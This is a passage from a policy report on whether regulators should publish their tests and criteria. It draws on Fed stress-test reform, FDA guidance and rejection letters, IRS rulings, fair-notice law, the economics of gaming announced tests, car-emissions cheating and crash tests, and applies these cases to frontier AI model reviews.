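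On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Banking groups including the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute sued the same month, arguing that the Fed was setting binding capital requirements with methods the public had never had a chance to comment on. *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes the suit's background.

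In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that its buffer would vary less from year to year. On October 24 it voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models in full, including the equations, coefficients, known limitations and alternatives that staff had considered. Each year it would publish a draft scenario for comment around October 15. The Fed also proposed moving the balance-sheet date back to September 30, because banks would otherwise have known the draft for two and a half months before the date on which the Fed examined their holdings.

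Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, supported the proposals on due process grounds. She argued that officials should not set capital requirements out of public sight, and that banks had long faced large yearly swings in their requirements with no meaningful way to appeal. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also regretted that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. In a paper for a 2019 conference on stress testing, Guynn had argued more broadly that Fed officials owe the public more openness because voters can't remove them, as they can a president or a member of Congress who hides too much.

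Barr cast the only vote against the proposal, partly because he worried that public comment would slow updates to the models. *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025) cites the regulator that tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government had to take over in 2008. That regulator spent more than five years taking its models through public comment and then never updated them. The Fed addressed this concern by requiring comment only for material changes, which it proposed to define as those that could move any one bank's capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

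Public comment may also weaken the models over time. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to complain about every assumption that raises their requirements and to stay silent about assumptions that are too generous. Academics and investors can comment too, but they have much less money at stake.

The same statement warns that banks will drop their own risk models in favour of the Fed's and crowd into the assets that those models treat as low-risk, so that one mistake could hurt them all at once. Fed staff conceded in their memo that disclosure could produce such a "model monoculture" and could delay changes to the models while risks built up. They still expected a net benefit, partly because banks could plan their capital better. Neither side could quantify the effect of gaming. Barr complained that the proposal acknowledged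 gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

Alongside disclosure, the Fed proposed new models for credit, trading and operational losses. Barr said these would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of bank revenues to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model relies on estimates from the banks. The $115 billion is the effect of changing the models, not of publishing them.

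### The outcome in 2026

On February 4, 2026, the Fed adopted scenarios for that year's stress test that were close to its drafts. It also froze every bank's capital buffer until 2027 while it worked on the reform. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

In the stress test results released on June 24, the largest banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 changes, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). One year's result can't show whether this happened because banks gamed the published models and scenarios. Barr had already described the draft scenario as one of the milder ones, and the banks may have been in better shape.

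The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, again by 6–1 (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that two-year averaging will start in 2028 and that the Fed expects the reforms together to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of a sudden market shock each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a bank that arranges its trades to survive one version still has to worry about the other.

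In September 2025, Barr had proposed that the Fed instead stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the ordinary requirements to compensate. The test would then only inform supervisors, so the legal argument for publishing the models would disappear, and the Fed could change them quickly and run several scenarios a year. Barr acknowledged that requirements would fit individual banks less well, so he would let the Fed set a special requirement for a particular bank in exceptional cases. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute called this poor policy that would "abandon" the move towards transparency.

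Barr's plan would let a regulator keep a good test secret because no automatic penalty depends on it. The plan is weakest in exceptional cases, because a bank given a special requirement after a secret test would know roughly as little about how it was judged as the banks that sued. American reviews of frontier models already work much like this. The tests are secret and no score formally blocks a release, but officials can still ask a company to wait.

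## What happens when agencies publish guidance on how they decide?

The Federal Reserve now publishes the equations it uses in stress tests, but few other agencies publish theirs. Most American agencies issue guidance instead. Whether an agency needs something firmer than guidance depends partly on how often the same question comes up.

### Rules pay when cases repeat

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the economics in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In Kaplow's account, rules and standards differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials do that work for a rule before anyone acts. Under a standard, companies have to guess when they act, and officials or judges settle the matter afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper overall if

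number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose the regulator in the invented hacking review had to spend $5 million on research to justify a limit of ten tasks out of 50, and the limit then saved the developer and the officials $400,000 in testing and legal argument at each review. With eight reviews a year, the savings would exceed the cost of the research at the 13th review, in the second year. But if a new generation of models made the limit meaningless after 12 months, it would have saved only $3.2 million.

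By this reasoning, a regulator should rely mostly on standards because frontier models are few and change fast. CAISI had completed little more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and California's threshold of 10^26 operations was outdated before the law's first year ended.

The saving per case may be much larger than in most fields, though, because a developer that misjudges a standard may have to leave a finished model idle for weeks. A clear limit that prevented a single $20 million delay would pay for its own research four times over. Developers would also use a rule while designing their models, so the number of reviews understates how often it would help.

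Kaplow points out that a standard becomes more like a rule once an early decision settles what it means. This works only if other people can read the decision, but officials cleared GPT-5.6 without publishing their reasons.

### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) cites estimates that a US agency's guidance can run to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations. Agencies can issue guidance quickly because, unlike a binding rule, it doesn't require public comment. In return, they are supposed to fairly consider requests from companies that want to do something different. An agency may order its front-line staff to follow the guidance strictly, but companies must then be able to reach a more senior official who can make exceptions.

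Critics say agencies break this bargain by using guidance to regulate without the required procedure. To test the complaint, Parrillo interviewed 135 people from government, industry and campaign groups in eight fields of regulation. The study began as a 2017 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Parrillo found the critics partly right. Companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and officials are sometimes inflexible, but both vary by field, depending on the law and how the agency works.

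One source of pressure is a requirement to get approval in advance, since a company that is waiting for permission loses money while it argues. Companies that deal with the same officials year after year also want to stay on good terms with them, and some of a company's own staff may insist on following the guidance. Where none of this applies, a company can compare the cost of following the guidance with the risk of ignoring it. The factors Parrillo examines can be combined roughly like this:

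expected cost of ignoring guidance = chance of detection × (cost of the proceedings + chance of losing × penalty)

If a company ignores an agency's guidance, it might have a 10% chance of being caught. It would then spend $2 million on proceedings and have an even chance of losing and paying another $10 million. The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is $700,000, so following it is worthwhile only if that costs less than $700,000. Parrillo found weak incentives to follow guidance among smaller employers under workplace-safety regulation.

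Frontier developers are at the other extreme. There are few of them, they need something close to permission, and they will return with another model within months. If the hacking regulator published a limit that it "normally" applied, they would probably still treat it as a rule.

Officials also have reasons not to depart from guidance, and much of the pressure on them comes from industry. If an agency excuses one company, that company's competitors complain. Members of Congress, journalists and campaigners may suspect favouritism, and officials worry that one exception will bring many more requests. Somebody has to examine each request, get senior approval and tell the rest of the agency the result. Companies may be reluctant to appeal to an official's superiors, who have institutional reasons to back their subordinates. Parrillo found that officials who refused to depart from guidance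 were not normally acting in bad faith.

One remedy is what Parrillo calls principled flexibility, in which an agency gives its reasons for each exception and makes the same exception for anyone in the same position. This takes staff time that many agencies don't have. A regulator of frontier models would have few cases, so it could consider each request carefully. It would also struggle to grant a developer an exception quietly, because all of the developer's rivals would be watching.

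Parrillo's interviews explain why people behave as they do, but they can't show how common the behaviour is. ACUS contacts suggested many of the interviewees and often arranged the interviews with officials. ACUS's *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (2017), a set of recommendations based on the study, still endorses guidance as a way to save agencies time and resources. In testimony to a House committee, Parrillo (2018) favoured working out reforms with individual agencies.

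### How the FDA tells applicants what it wants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest comparison to a licensing regime for AI. A company may not sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company produces most of the evidence.

The FDA publishes a draft of each guidance document and usually takes comments for 60 days before issuing the final version, according to *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines*, a comparison with its European counterpart. It also publishes a yearly list of the documents it plans to write or revise. In its standard wording, the FDA describes guidance as its "current thinking" and explains that "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement.

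A company can also ask about its own product before it applies. Drug companies typically meet FDA staff before human trials begin, before the large final trials, and before they submit an application. A device company can send written questions and get written answers, often with a meeting. This advice does not normally bind the FDA, but a company can learn early that the agency would reject its planned study.

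Since 1997, drug companies have been able to ask the FDA for a firmer commitment, called a Special Protocol Assessment. The company sends the FDA the full plan for a trial, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it agrees to the plan in writing, it can't later object to the design unless the company departs from the plan or a substantial scientific issue emerges after the trial has begun. The agreement covers only the design, so a drug can still fail because of poor results or side effects.

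The scientific exception delayed wider approval of a purified fish-oil drug made by Amarin. The FDA had agreed to a trial that tested whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the trial succeeded. Meanwhile, large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks, and in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. It approved a wider use of the drug in 2019, after another trial counted heart attacks and strokes directly and found a benefit.

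An AI regulator could agree on a testing plan with a developer in the same way. It would probably need the scientific exception more often than the FDA does, because researchers' understanding of which tests predict real harm is changing faster than cardiology did in those years.

### How long the first device waits

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, compared how long the FDA took to review the first device of each type, as defined by the agency's product codes, with how long it took to review the next one submitted after the first was approved. The study covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, from three decades of FDA approvals. After allowing for differences between companies, medical specialities and years, Stern found that the first device's review took 7.2 months longer, or 34%.

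Drugs show almost the opposite pattern. In earlier research that Stern cites, the second drug in a market waited about a week longer than the first. Drug trials follow a standard sequence, so even the first applicant for a new kind of drug knows roughly what to submit. Devices vary so much that the FDA has never managed to write one set of trial requirements for all of them. Stern describes how Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

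To test whether pioneers wait longer because reviewers don't understand a new technology, Stern sorted 183 heart devices into eight groups by function. Some devices had received a new product code only because of a design change. From 1997, for example, some implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, got new codes although the FDA had been approving defibrillators since the 1980s. The first device in a new code still took 5 to 7 months longer, even if the FDA already knew the technology well. After Stern accounted for the product code, being the first device in a functional group made no measurable difference.

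Stern concludes that the delay comes mainly from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how reviewers should assess it. If so, published guidance should shorten reviews. Stern looked at four guidance documents that the FDA issued for types of heart device it had already approved several times. The table gives the average approval times, unadjusted for other factors.

| Device | Date of guidance | Months before | Months after | Approvals in the sample |
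|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Stern estimates that guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months overall, or about 40%. The abstract of the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives no figure but reports that guidelines "meaningfully reduced" approval times.

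The 40% is much less certain than the 34%, because only 15 of the 64 approvals came after guidance. Some of those 15 reviews might have been quicker anyway, since the FDA publishes guidance when it has worked out how to assess a product. Stern's other results make this less likely, because approval times did not keep falling with each new device after the first. But the sample contains only approved devices, so any application that arrived after the guidance and was still under review when Stern collected the data would be missing. This would make the later reviews look faster than they were. Stern measured speed, and faster approval is an improvement only if the devices are as safe as before.

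Stern estimates that a pioneer's extra wait costs at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies are less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they find the wait harder to afford. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern recommends that the FDA release guidance for specific products sooner and meet with companies earlier.

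The FDA wrote its guidance on drug-eluting stents after five companies had submitted products and it had approved four. An AI regulator that waited that long would publish its criteria for one generation of models when developers were already training the next. But Stern thinks much of what applicants lacked was knowledge of which studies to submit and in what form. A regulator could publish that information without deciding on a threshold.

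### What rejection letters showed about companies' own accounts

When the FDA turns down an application, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. For a long time, the public usually learned the reasons only from the company. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024, all for products it had since approved. In September, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA added 89 letters for products that it had rejected and the companies had abandoned, and promised to release new letters promptly.

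HMP Global Learning Network cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies' public statements omitted 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had required a new trial, companies failed to mention it 40% of the time.

In July 2026, Ascelia Pharma announced that the FDA had declined to approve its MRI contrast drug and asked for more clinical data and documents. Days after the FDA published its decision letter, the company issued a longer account. According to PharmaVoice, a first group of radiologists had not found the drug superior, so Ascelia had tried again with new readers. The FDA thought knowledge of the earlier results might have biased the new readers' training. Ascelia disputed this and said the readers had seen neither the images nor the earlier results.

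The FDA's rejection letters sometimes explain less than the companies' announcements. When the FDA rejected Galderma's competitor to Botox, it blacked out most of the details in its letter, and Galderma's announcement explained more.

The FDA's 2015 findings are another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of the June directive. However, Anthropic described the government's objection in some detail, while the drug companies mostly left the objections out.

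Publication also pressures companies to be accurate. The law firm Debevoise, in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), warned clients that investors could now compare a company's statements with the FDA's reasons and use any discrepancy in a lawsuit. Investment analysts told BioSpace that investors were "unanimously positive" about the first release of the letters.

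On April 20, 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to warn companies before publishing letters and give them ten days to object. The company listed published letters that it said contained sensitive information the FDA should have removed. Another company, Capricor, complained that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misread its data, Fierce Biotech reported.

The legal basis was also uncertain. An FDA regulation treats the existence of a pending application as confidential, and one lawyer told RAPS that it prohibits the agency from releasing letters about unapproved products. The consumer group CSPI (2026) wants the FDA to publish more of its refusals but agrees that the legal basis is unclear. The agency stopped releasing letters in April and resumed on July 10 with a batch of 14, mostly about manufacturing problems. By then it had asked Congress for explicit authority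 and planned to propose a new rule in October, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026).

The FDA expects the letters to help later applicants avoid the same mistakes, but it is too early to know whether they do. Heavy redaction will limit the benefit. Outside experts have suggested that the FDA publish a short neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable, and require companies to justify each proposed redaction, as European regulators do (RAPS describes the proposal).

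An AI regulator would find the same problem harder, because its reason for holding back a model might be a working method of attack. It could still publish what kind of evidence it found lacking, as the FDA often does.

### Answers to one company, and a formula that stays secret

Some agencies will tell a company in advance how they would treat its plan. ACUS's *Individualized guidance in the federal bureaucracy* explains that people ask for this advice because they want to know how an agency would apply the law to their own facts.

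A company that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law can describe it to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the staff are satisfied, they may reply in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement action. The Commission publishes the request and the reply, sometimes after a delay to protect the company's plans. The letter doesn't bind the Commission or a court, but lawyers study these letters to see what the staff have accepted.

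The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes a stronger promise. For a fee, it will issue a private ruling on how it would tax a planned transaction, and it is normally bound by the ruling if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. It then publishes the ruling without the taxpayer's name. Other taxpayers can't cite it as precedent, so the IRS can rule on one case without binding itself in the next.

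Both systems turn a private question into public information about how the agency decides. The June executive order similarly lets a developer ask whether an unfinished model counts as covered, but it does not provide for publishing the answers. Removing names would also protect a frontier developer much less than it protects a taxpayer. If officials had published an anonymous ruling in the spring of 2026 about a model with exceptional hacking skills, most readers would have guessed that it was Anthropic's.

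The IRS keeps secret the formula its computers use to score tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the amount owed. The formula is based on the results of past audits, and staff use the scores to help choose which returns to examine. A taxpayer who knew the formula could keep each deduction just below the level that attracts attention. Congress has protected these selection methods from disclosure where releasing them would seriously harm tax enforcement.

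Honest taxpayers lose little from this secrecy, because the formula affects only who gets an audit. The tax they owe depends on published law, and they can challenge the result of an audit in court. The classified threshold in the June order works somewhat like the audit formula, because it selects the models that officials will look at. Honest developers are hurt more by not knowing what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, which is closer to keeping the tax rates secret.

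### How far American law allows secret criteria

US courts limit an agency's power to punish a company for breaking a requirement the company could not have known about. The leading case is *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric distilled solvent contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, so that it could reuse most of the solvent, and burned the PCBs that were left. The Environmental Protection Agency read its regulations as requiring the company to burn the contaminated solvent without distilling it first, and fined the company $25,000. The appeals court accepted the agency's reading as permissible but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's public statements.

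This principle, called fair notice, can apply to licences as well as fines. In 1987 the same court overturned the Federal Communications Commission's dismissal of radio licence applications that the applicant had filed at the wrong office, because the filing rules were unclear. A court could therefore overturn a future AI licensing agency's decision to reject a model for breaking a requirement that no developer could have found. Fair notice helps companies much less under a voluntary framework. A company that agrees to delay its launch has received no penalty for a court to cancel, and officials can usually tell a company what to do from now on even if their earlier statements were unclear.

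The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records, and it also requires agencies to publish their general policies and binding rules. Agencies generally can't rely on an unpublished policy against someone who didn't know its terms. Courts describe the Act as a safeguard against "secret law". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court ordered the federal labor board to release memos explaining why its lawyers had decided not to pursue complaints, because the memos contained the board's working law. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) includes advice on how agencies should put such decisions online.

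A company that already knows the terms of an unpublished policy gets less protection. Officials could argue that the companies at the August briefing knew the framework's terms, but they could not argue this about a smaller developer that wasn't invited.

The Act also has nine exemptions. In the lawsuit over the framework, the government relies on the one for classified records. Judges can check whether officials followed the classification rules, but they rarely overrule officials' judgment about the danger of disclosure. Another exemption protects law enforcement techniques and guidelines if releasing them could help people evade the law.

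For decades, agencies also withheld other internal documents because readers might use them to get around the rules. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a dispute over maps of explosives stores. An agency therefore can't withhold a document just because people might use it to game the rules. The document has to fall under one of the exemptions, or Congress has to protect it by law, as it did with the audit formula. CAISI might struggle to withhold even its test questions if they were not classified, because it tests models under voluntary agreements, which doesn't look much like law enforcement.

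## When does publishing a test help firms game it?

Agencies are sometimes right to fear that firms will use a published document to get around the rules, but a US agency can no longer withhold a document for that reason alone. Whether firms would exploit a published test depends partly on how much they lose by failing it. Lazear (2006) showed why in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using speeding drivers as a metaphor for pupils preparing for an exam.

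### Police who can watch ten kilometres

Suppose the police can watch 10 km of a 100 km road, and a driver gains $5 from speeding on each kilometre. If the police hide, every kilometre has a one-in-ten chance of a patrol. With a fine of $100, speeding costs a driver an average of $10 per kilometre, more than the $5 gain, so drivers slow down along the whole road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down on those 10 km and speed on the other 90.

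If the fine is cut to $40, hidden patrols cost a speeding driver only $4 per kilometre on average, so everybody speeds everywhere. Announced patrols still work on the 10 km they cover, because speeding drivers there are certain to pay $40. In this example, hiding the patrols is better when the fine is above $50, and announcing them is better when it is below.

The police can often do better still by announcing a stretch of road and hiding their patrols within it. With a fine of $40, they could say that the patrols will be somewhere in a particular 79 km. Each of those kilometres then has a 10 in 79 chance of a patrol, so speeding on it costs $5.06 on average, just enough to deter drivers. The table gives the distance over which drivers keep to the limit.

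| Fine | Patrols hidden anywhere | Patrols announced | Patrols hidden within an announced stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 km | 10 km | 100 km |
| $40 | None | 10 km | 79 km |
| $10 | None | 10 km | 19 km |

Economists have used similar reasoning to explain police crackdowns. According to Eeckhout, Persico and Todd's *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), police trying to minimize crime may do best to enforce the law very heavily for short, randomly chosen periods.

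Lazear argued that pupils who find learning hard need to know exactly what the exam will cover, or studying won't seem worth the effort, but that pupils who learn easily will study more widely if the exam is less specific.

An AI regulator that can test for only 10 of 100 known hazards is in much the same position as the police. Suppose each hazard costs a developer $5 million to fix, and the regulator refuses any model that fails a test. If the regulator names the ten hazards in advance and a refusal would cost the developer more than $50 million, the developer fixes those ten and ignores the other 90.

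If the regulator keeps secret which ten hazards it tests, the developer does best to fix either everything or nothing. Leaving just ten hazards unfixed would save $50 million but bring a 67% chance of refusal. Fixing everything costs $500 million, so the developer will do it only if a refusal would cost more than that. Otherwise, it gives up on approval. The public then loses the model under licensing, while under a voluntary scheme the developer may release it without any of the fixes.

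As with the police, the regulator could publish a longer list and draw from it. If a refusal would cost the developer $400 million, it would fix all the hazards on a list of 79, at a cost of $395 million. A refusal would cost some developers more than others, so the same secret test could make one fix everything and drive another away.

These results depend on the developer not learning which hazards the regulator has picked. If the regulator reuses the same ten, or tells developers which ones they failed and then tests for them again, developers will soon know the test in advance. The results also assume that each fix removes only one hazard. If one change to the training data removes many at once, an announced test does more good than the example suggests. Finally, they assume that all hazards matter equally. If a few hazards cause most of the harm, the regulator should test for those and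 announce that it will.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a firm that passes a test is safe on what the test covers. A driver who slows down near a patrol is driving more safely there, but a firm can sometimes pass an announced test without becoming any safer, even on what the test covers.

### Hiding how much each task counts

Lazear assumes that the examiner can test only some topics. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, show that secrecy can help even an examiner who measures everything. Their theory is about an employer and a worker with two tasks, but it translates easily to reviews of AI models.

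Suppose a regulator scores each model on two hazards, help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. For every company, one of these takes 20% more effort to reduce, and only the company knows which. If the regulator publishes a formula that counts the two equally, each company puts all its effort into its easier hazard, because a point there is worth just as much. Ederer and colleagues prove that letting companies choose among several published formulas doesn't solve this, as long as each formula just adds up weighted scores. Any formula that rewards one type of company enough to work on its harder hazard is even more attractive to the other type, which finds that hazard easier.

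The regulator can instead announce that it will toss a coin and count only one hazard. A company that has worked on just one of them now has an even chance of earning nothing, so if it dislikes risk, it hedges by working on both. In the paper's model, the remaining imbalance in this case is

gap in effort = ln(λ) / (r × β)

where λ is how many times more the harder hazard costs (here 1.2), r is how much the company dislikes risk and β is the reward for each unit of progress. A company with barely enough dislike of risk to hedge at all still puts nearly everything into its cheaper hazard. One that dislikes risk twice as much puts 76% of its effort there, and one that dislikes it ten times as much puts in 55%.

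People often game published weights in simple ways. US News ranks American law schools with a public formula, which gave 25% of the weight to selectivity when Ederer and colleagues wrote about it. Some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

Uncertainty is a burden for the company, though. In the paper, the employer has to pay the worker extra to accept it. A regulator wouldn't compensate companies for it, so some might stay out of a voluntary review.

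Ederer and colleagues also list the cases in which a published formula works better. If the regulator knows which hazard each company finds harder, it can openly give that hazard more weight. If a company finds both equally hard, it has no reason to neglect either. If companies prefer the easier hazard more strongly than the regulator prefers balance, the regulator should let them specialise. And if a company hardly minds risk, as may be common among large companies with many products, a coin toss will not change what it does.

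The restriction to formulas that add up weighted scores matters even more for a regulator. The paper acknowledges that a complicated published formula could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, but sets such formulas aside as hard to describe and understand. A regulator can simply publish a separate pass mark for each hazard, so that a high score on one never makes up for a low score on another. Hidden weights are therefore much more useful to someone who has to give a single overall grade, as in a ranking, than to someone who can refuse a model for one serious failing.

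### The speed limit is public

The police in Lazear's example hide where they stand, but not the speed limit. The limit is a criterion, and the position of the patrols is a test condition, meaning a detail of when, where or how somebody checks. People who argue for secrecy often don't say which of the two they want to keep secret, but the consequences for honest firms are very different. As with the tax service's secret audit formula, honest drivers lose little by not knowing where the police are, but without signs they would have to guess the speed limit.

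Ederer and colleagues do make a case for hiding part of the criteria, since the weights decide what counts as a good score. But the company in their model knows both possible formulas and the odds of each, and lacks only the result of the coin toss. They report that the scheme works much the same way if the employer chooses the weights at the end instead of committing to a coin toss, which is closer to the discretion officials have now. Even then, the company knows which tasks might count.

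A hidden condition that changes how hard the test is becomes part of the criterion in practice. A car that passes on a flat route and fails on a steep one has in effect faced two different limits. A regulator that varies its conditions should therefore keep the difficulty about the same or tell firms how far the conditions can vary.

### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

European regulators measure a new car's CO2 emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Carmakers knew the pattern in advance and could tune cars for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an independent research institute, has compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records. Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* reported the ICCT's finding that emissions on the road were 9% above the official value in 2001 and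 42% above it in 2016. The gap cost the average driver about €400 a year in extra fuel. Over the last few years of that period, emissions fell nearly 11% in the laboratory but only 2% on the road.

A new test procedure with more realistic driving came in from 2017. According to an early ICCT analysis, it gave CO2 values about 21% higher than the old one. The same analysis put the gap between official and real-world emissions for 2018 cars at roughly 14% under the new procedure and around 40% under the old. Later ICCT figures for the same year, reported in newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024), are 8% and 33%. In both estimates, the gap is about 25 percentage points smaller under the new test.

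The gap between official and real emissions then began to grow again, reaching 14.1% for cars built in 2022 (ICCT, 2024). Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported that the comparison used data on more than 160,000 cars, and that official emissions had fallen by 7.3% since 2018 while real ones had fallen by 2.3%. On these figures, the gap widened by about 1.5 points a year under the new test, down from 2.2 under the old one. The new test was much more accurate, but carmakers may have been learning to game it almost as fast.

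TNO (2025), a report by a Dutch research organisation, found a different pattern in Dutch drivers' data, with the gap shrinking until 2022 and growing only since then. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real life conditions* gives the European Commission's figures for 2021 cars as 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. These are higher than either ICCT estimate, although the Commission agrees that the new procedure roughly halved the gap. A gap also does not prove gaming, since people may drive faster or use more air conditioning than they used to.

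Regulators had to tell carmakers their CO2 targets, because carmakers plan their model ranges around them for years. An unpredictable pattern of speeds would have made it harder to tune cars for the test, but most of the improvement came from using a realistic pattern, which regulators also published. The ICCT wants to go further and correct the official values with data from the road, so that carmakers would gain little from tuning cars for the laboratory.

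Keeping a test secret doesn't reduce errors that come from the regulator's own assumptions. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official CO2 value on average in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do.

Volkswagen cheated outright on emissions tests of its diesel cars. The company installed software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. During a test the car controlled its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen put this software, known as a defeat device, in about 11 million cars worldwide. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT,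 drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger settlements with car owners.

A secret limit would have been useless against Volkswagen's software, which cleaned up the exhaust in any test it recognised. The regulators needed to hide that a test was taking place. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would run additional tests, without saying what they would be. The limit for nitrogen oxides remained public.

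The EU added on-road tests for new types of car in 2017, at first allowing cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The published rules specify the permitted range of temperatures and altitudes and the mix of town, country and motorway driving, but traffic and weather make every drive different. This is similar to announcing which stretch of road will be patrolled but not where the patrols will be. The tests also deter more cheating than their number suggests, because carmakers now know that being caught can cost billions.

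### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, rates cars by crashing them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph, as when a front corner strikes a tree. The test always used the driver's side. Carmakers responded with real improvements. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

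In 2016, the institute took seven small SUVs rated "good" on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned "good" again. Three would have earned "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver's-side test had, and the door came open. For the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and its door hinge pillar tore off.

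With their bumper covers removed, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did substantially worse on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or thicker material only for the driver. Some differences between sides are not signs of gaming. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side regardless of the test, and the institute thought the small gaps for the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could be normal variation between tests.

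As with the announced patrol, the test made drivers safer and left passengers no worse off than before. The institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But passengers were at risk too. More than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

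The institute could have kept the criterion public and tossed a coin to decide which side to test. Suppose that strengthening one side costs a carmaker $20 million. If the institute always tests the driver's side, the carmaker strengthens that side when a good rating is worth more than $20 million. If a coin decides, the carmaker strengthens both sides when the rating is worth more than $40 million and neither when it is worth less. The coin toss would probably have led carmakers to strengthen both sides of popular models, but it might have left even the driver unprotected in models that sold poorly. Buyers would also have found it hard to compare a car tested on the left with one tested on the right.

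The institute chose to crash both sides and publish both ratings. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable rating on the passenger's side to win the institute's highest award, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported. In the first official round, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. None had a structure rated poor or marginal. These cars are only roughly comparable with the seven SUVs because they were newer and of a different kind, but their makers had also had more than a year's warning that the institute might rate the passenger's side.

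A second tester can make gaming harder, just as a second test can. The institute also checked the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V in its older test, which covers 40% of the car's width, and found little difference from the driver's side. Its engineers pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run a version of that test on the other side, so a model sold worldwide needs protection on both. No other organisation ran the narrower test, so carmakers could prepare for it by strengthening only the driver's side.

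### Chips designed to fit under a line

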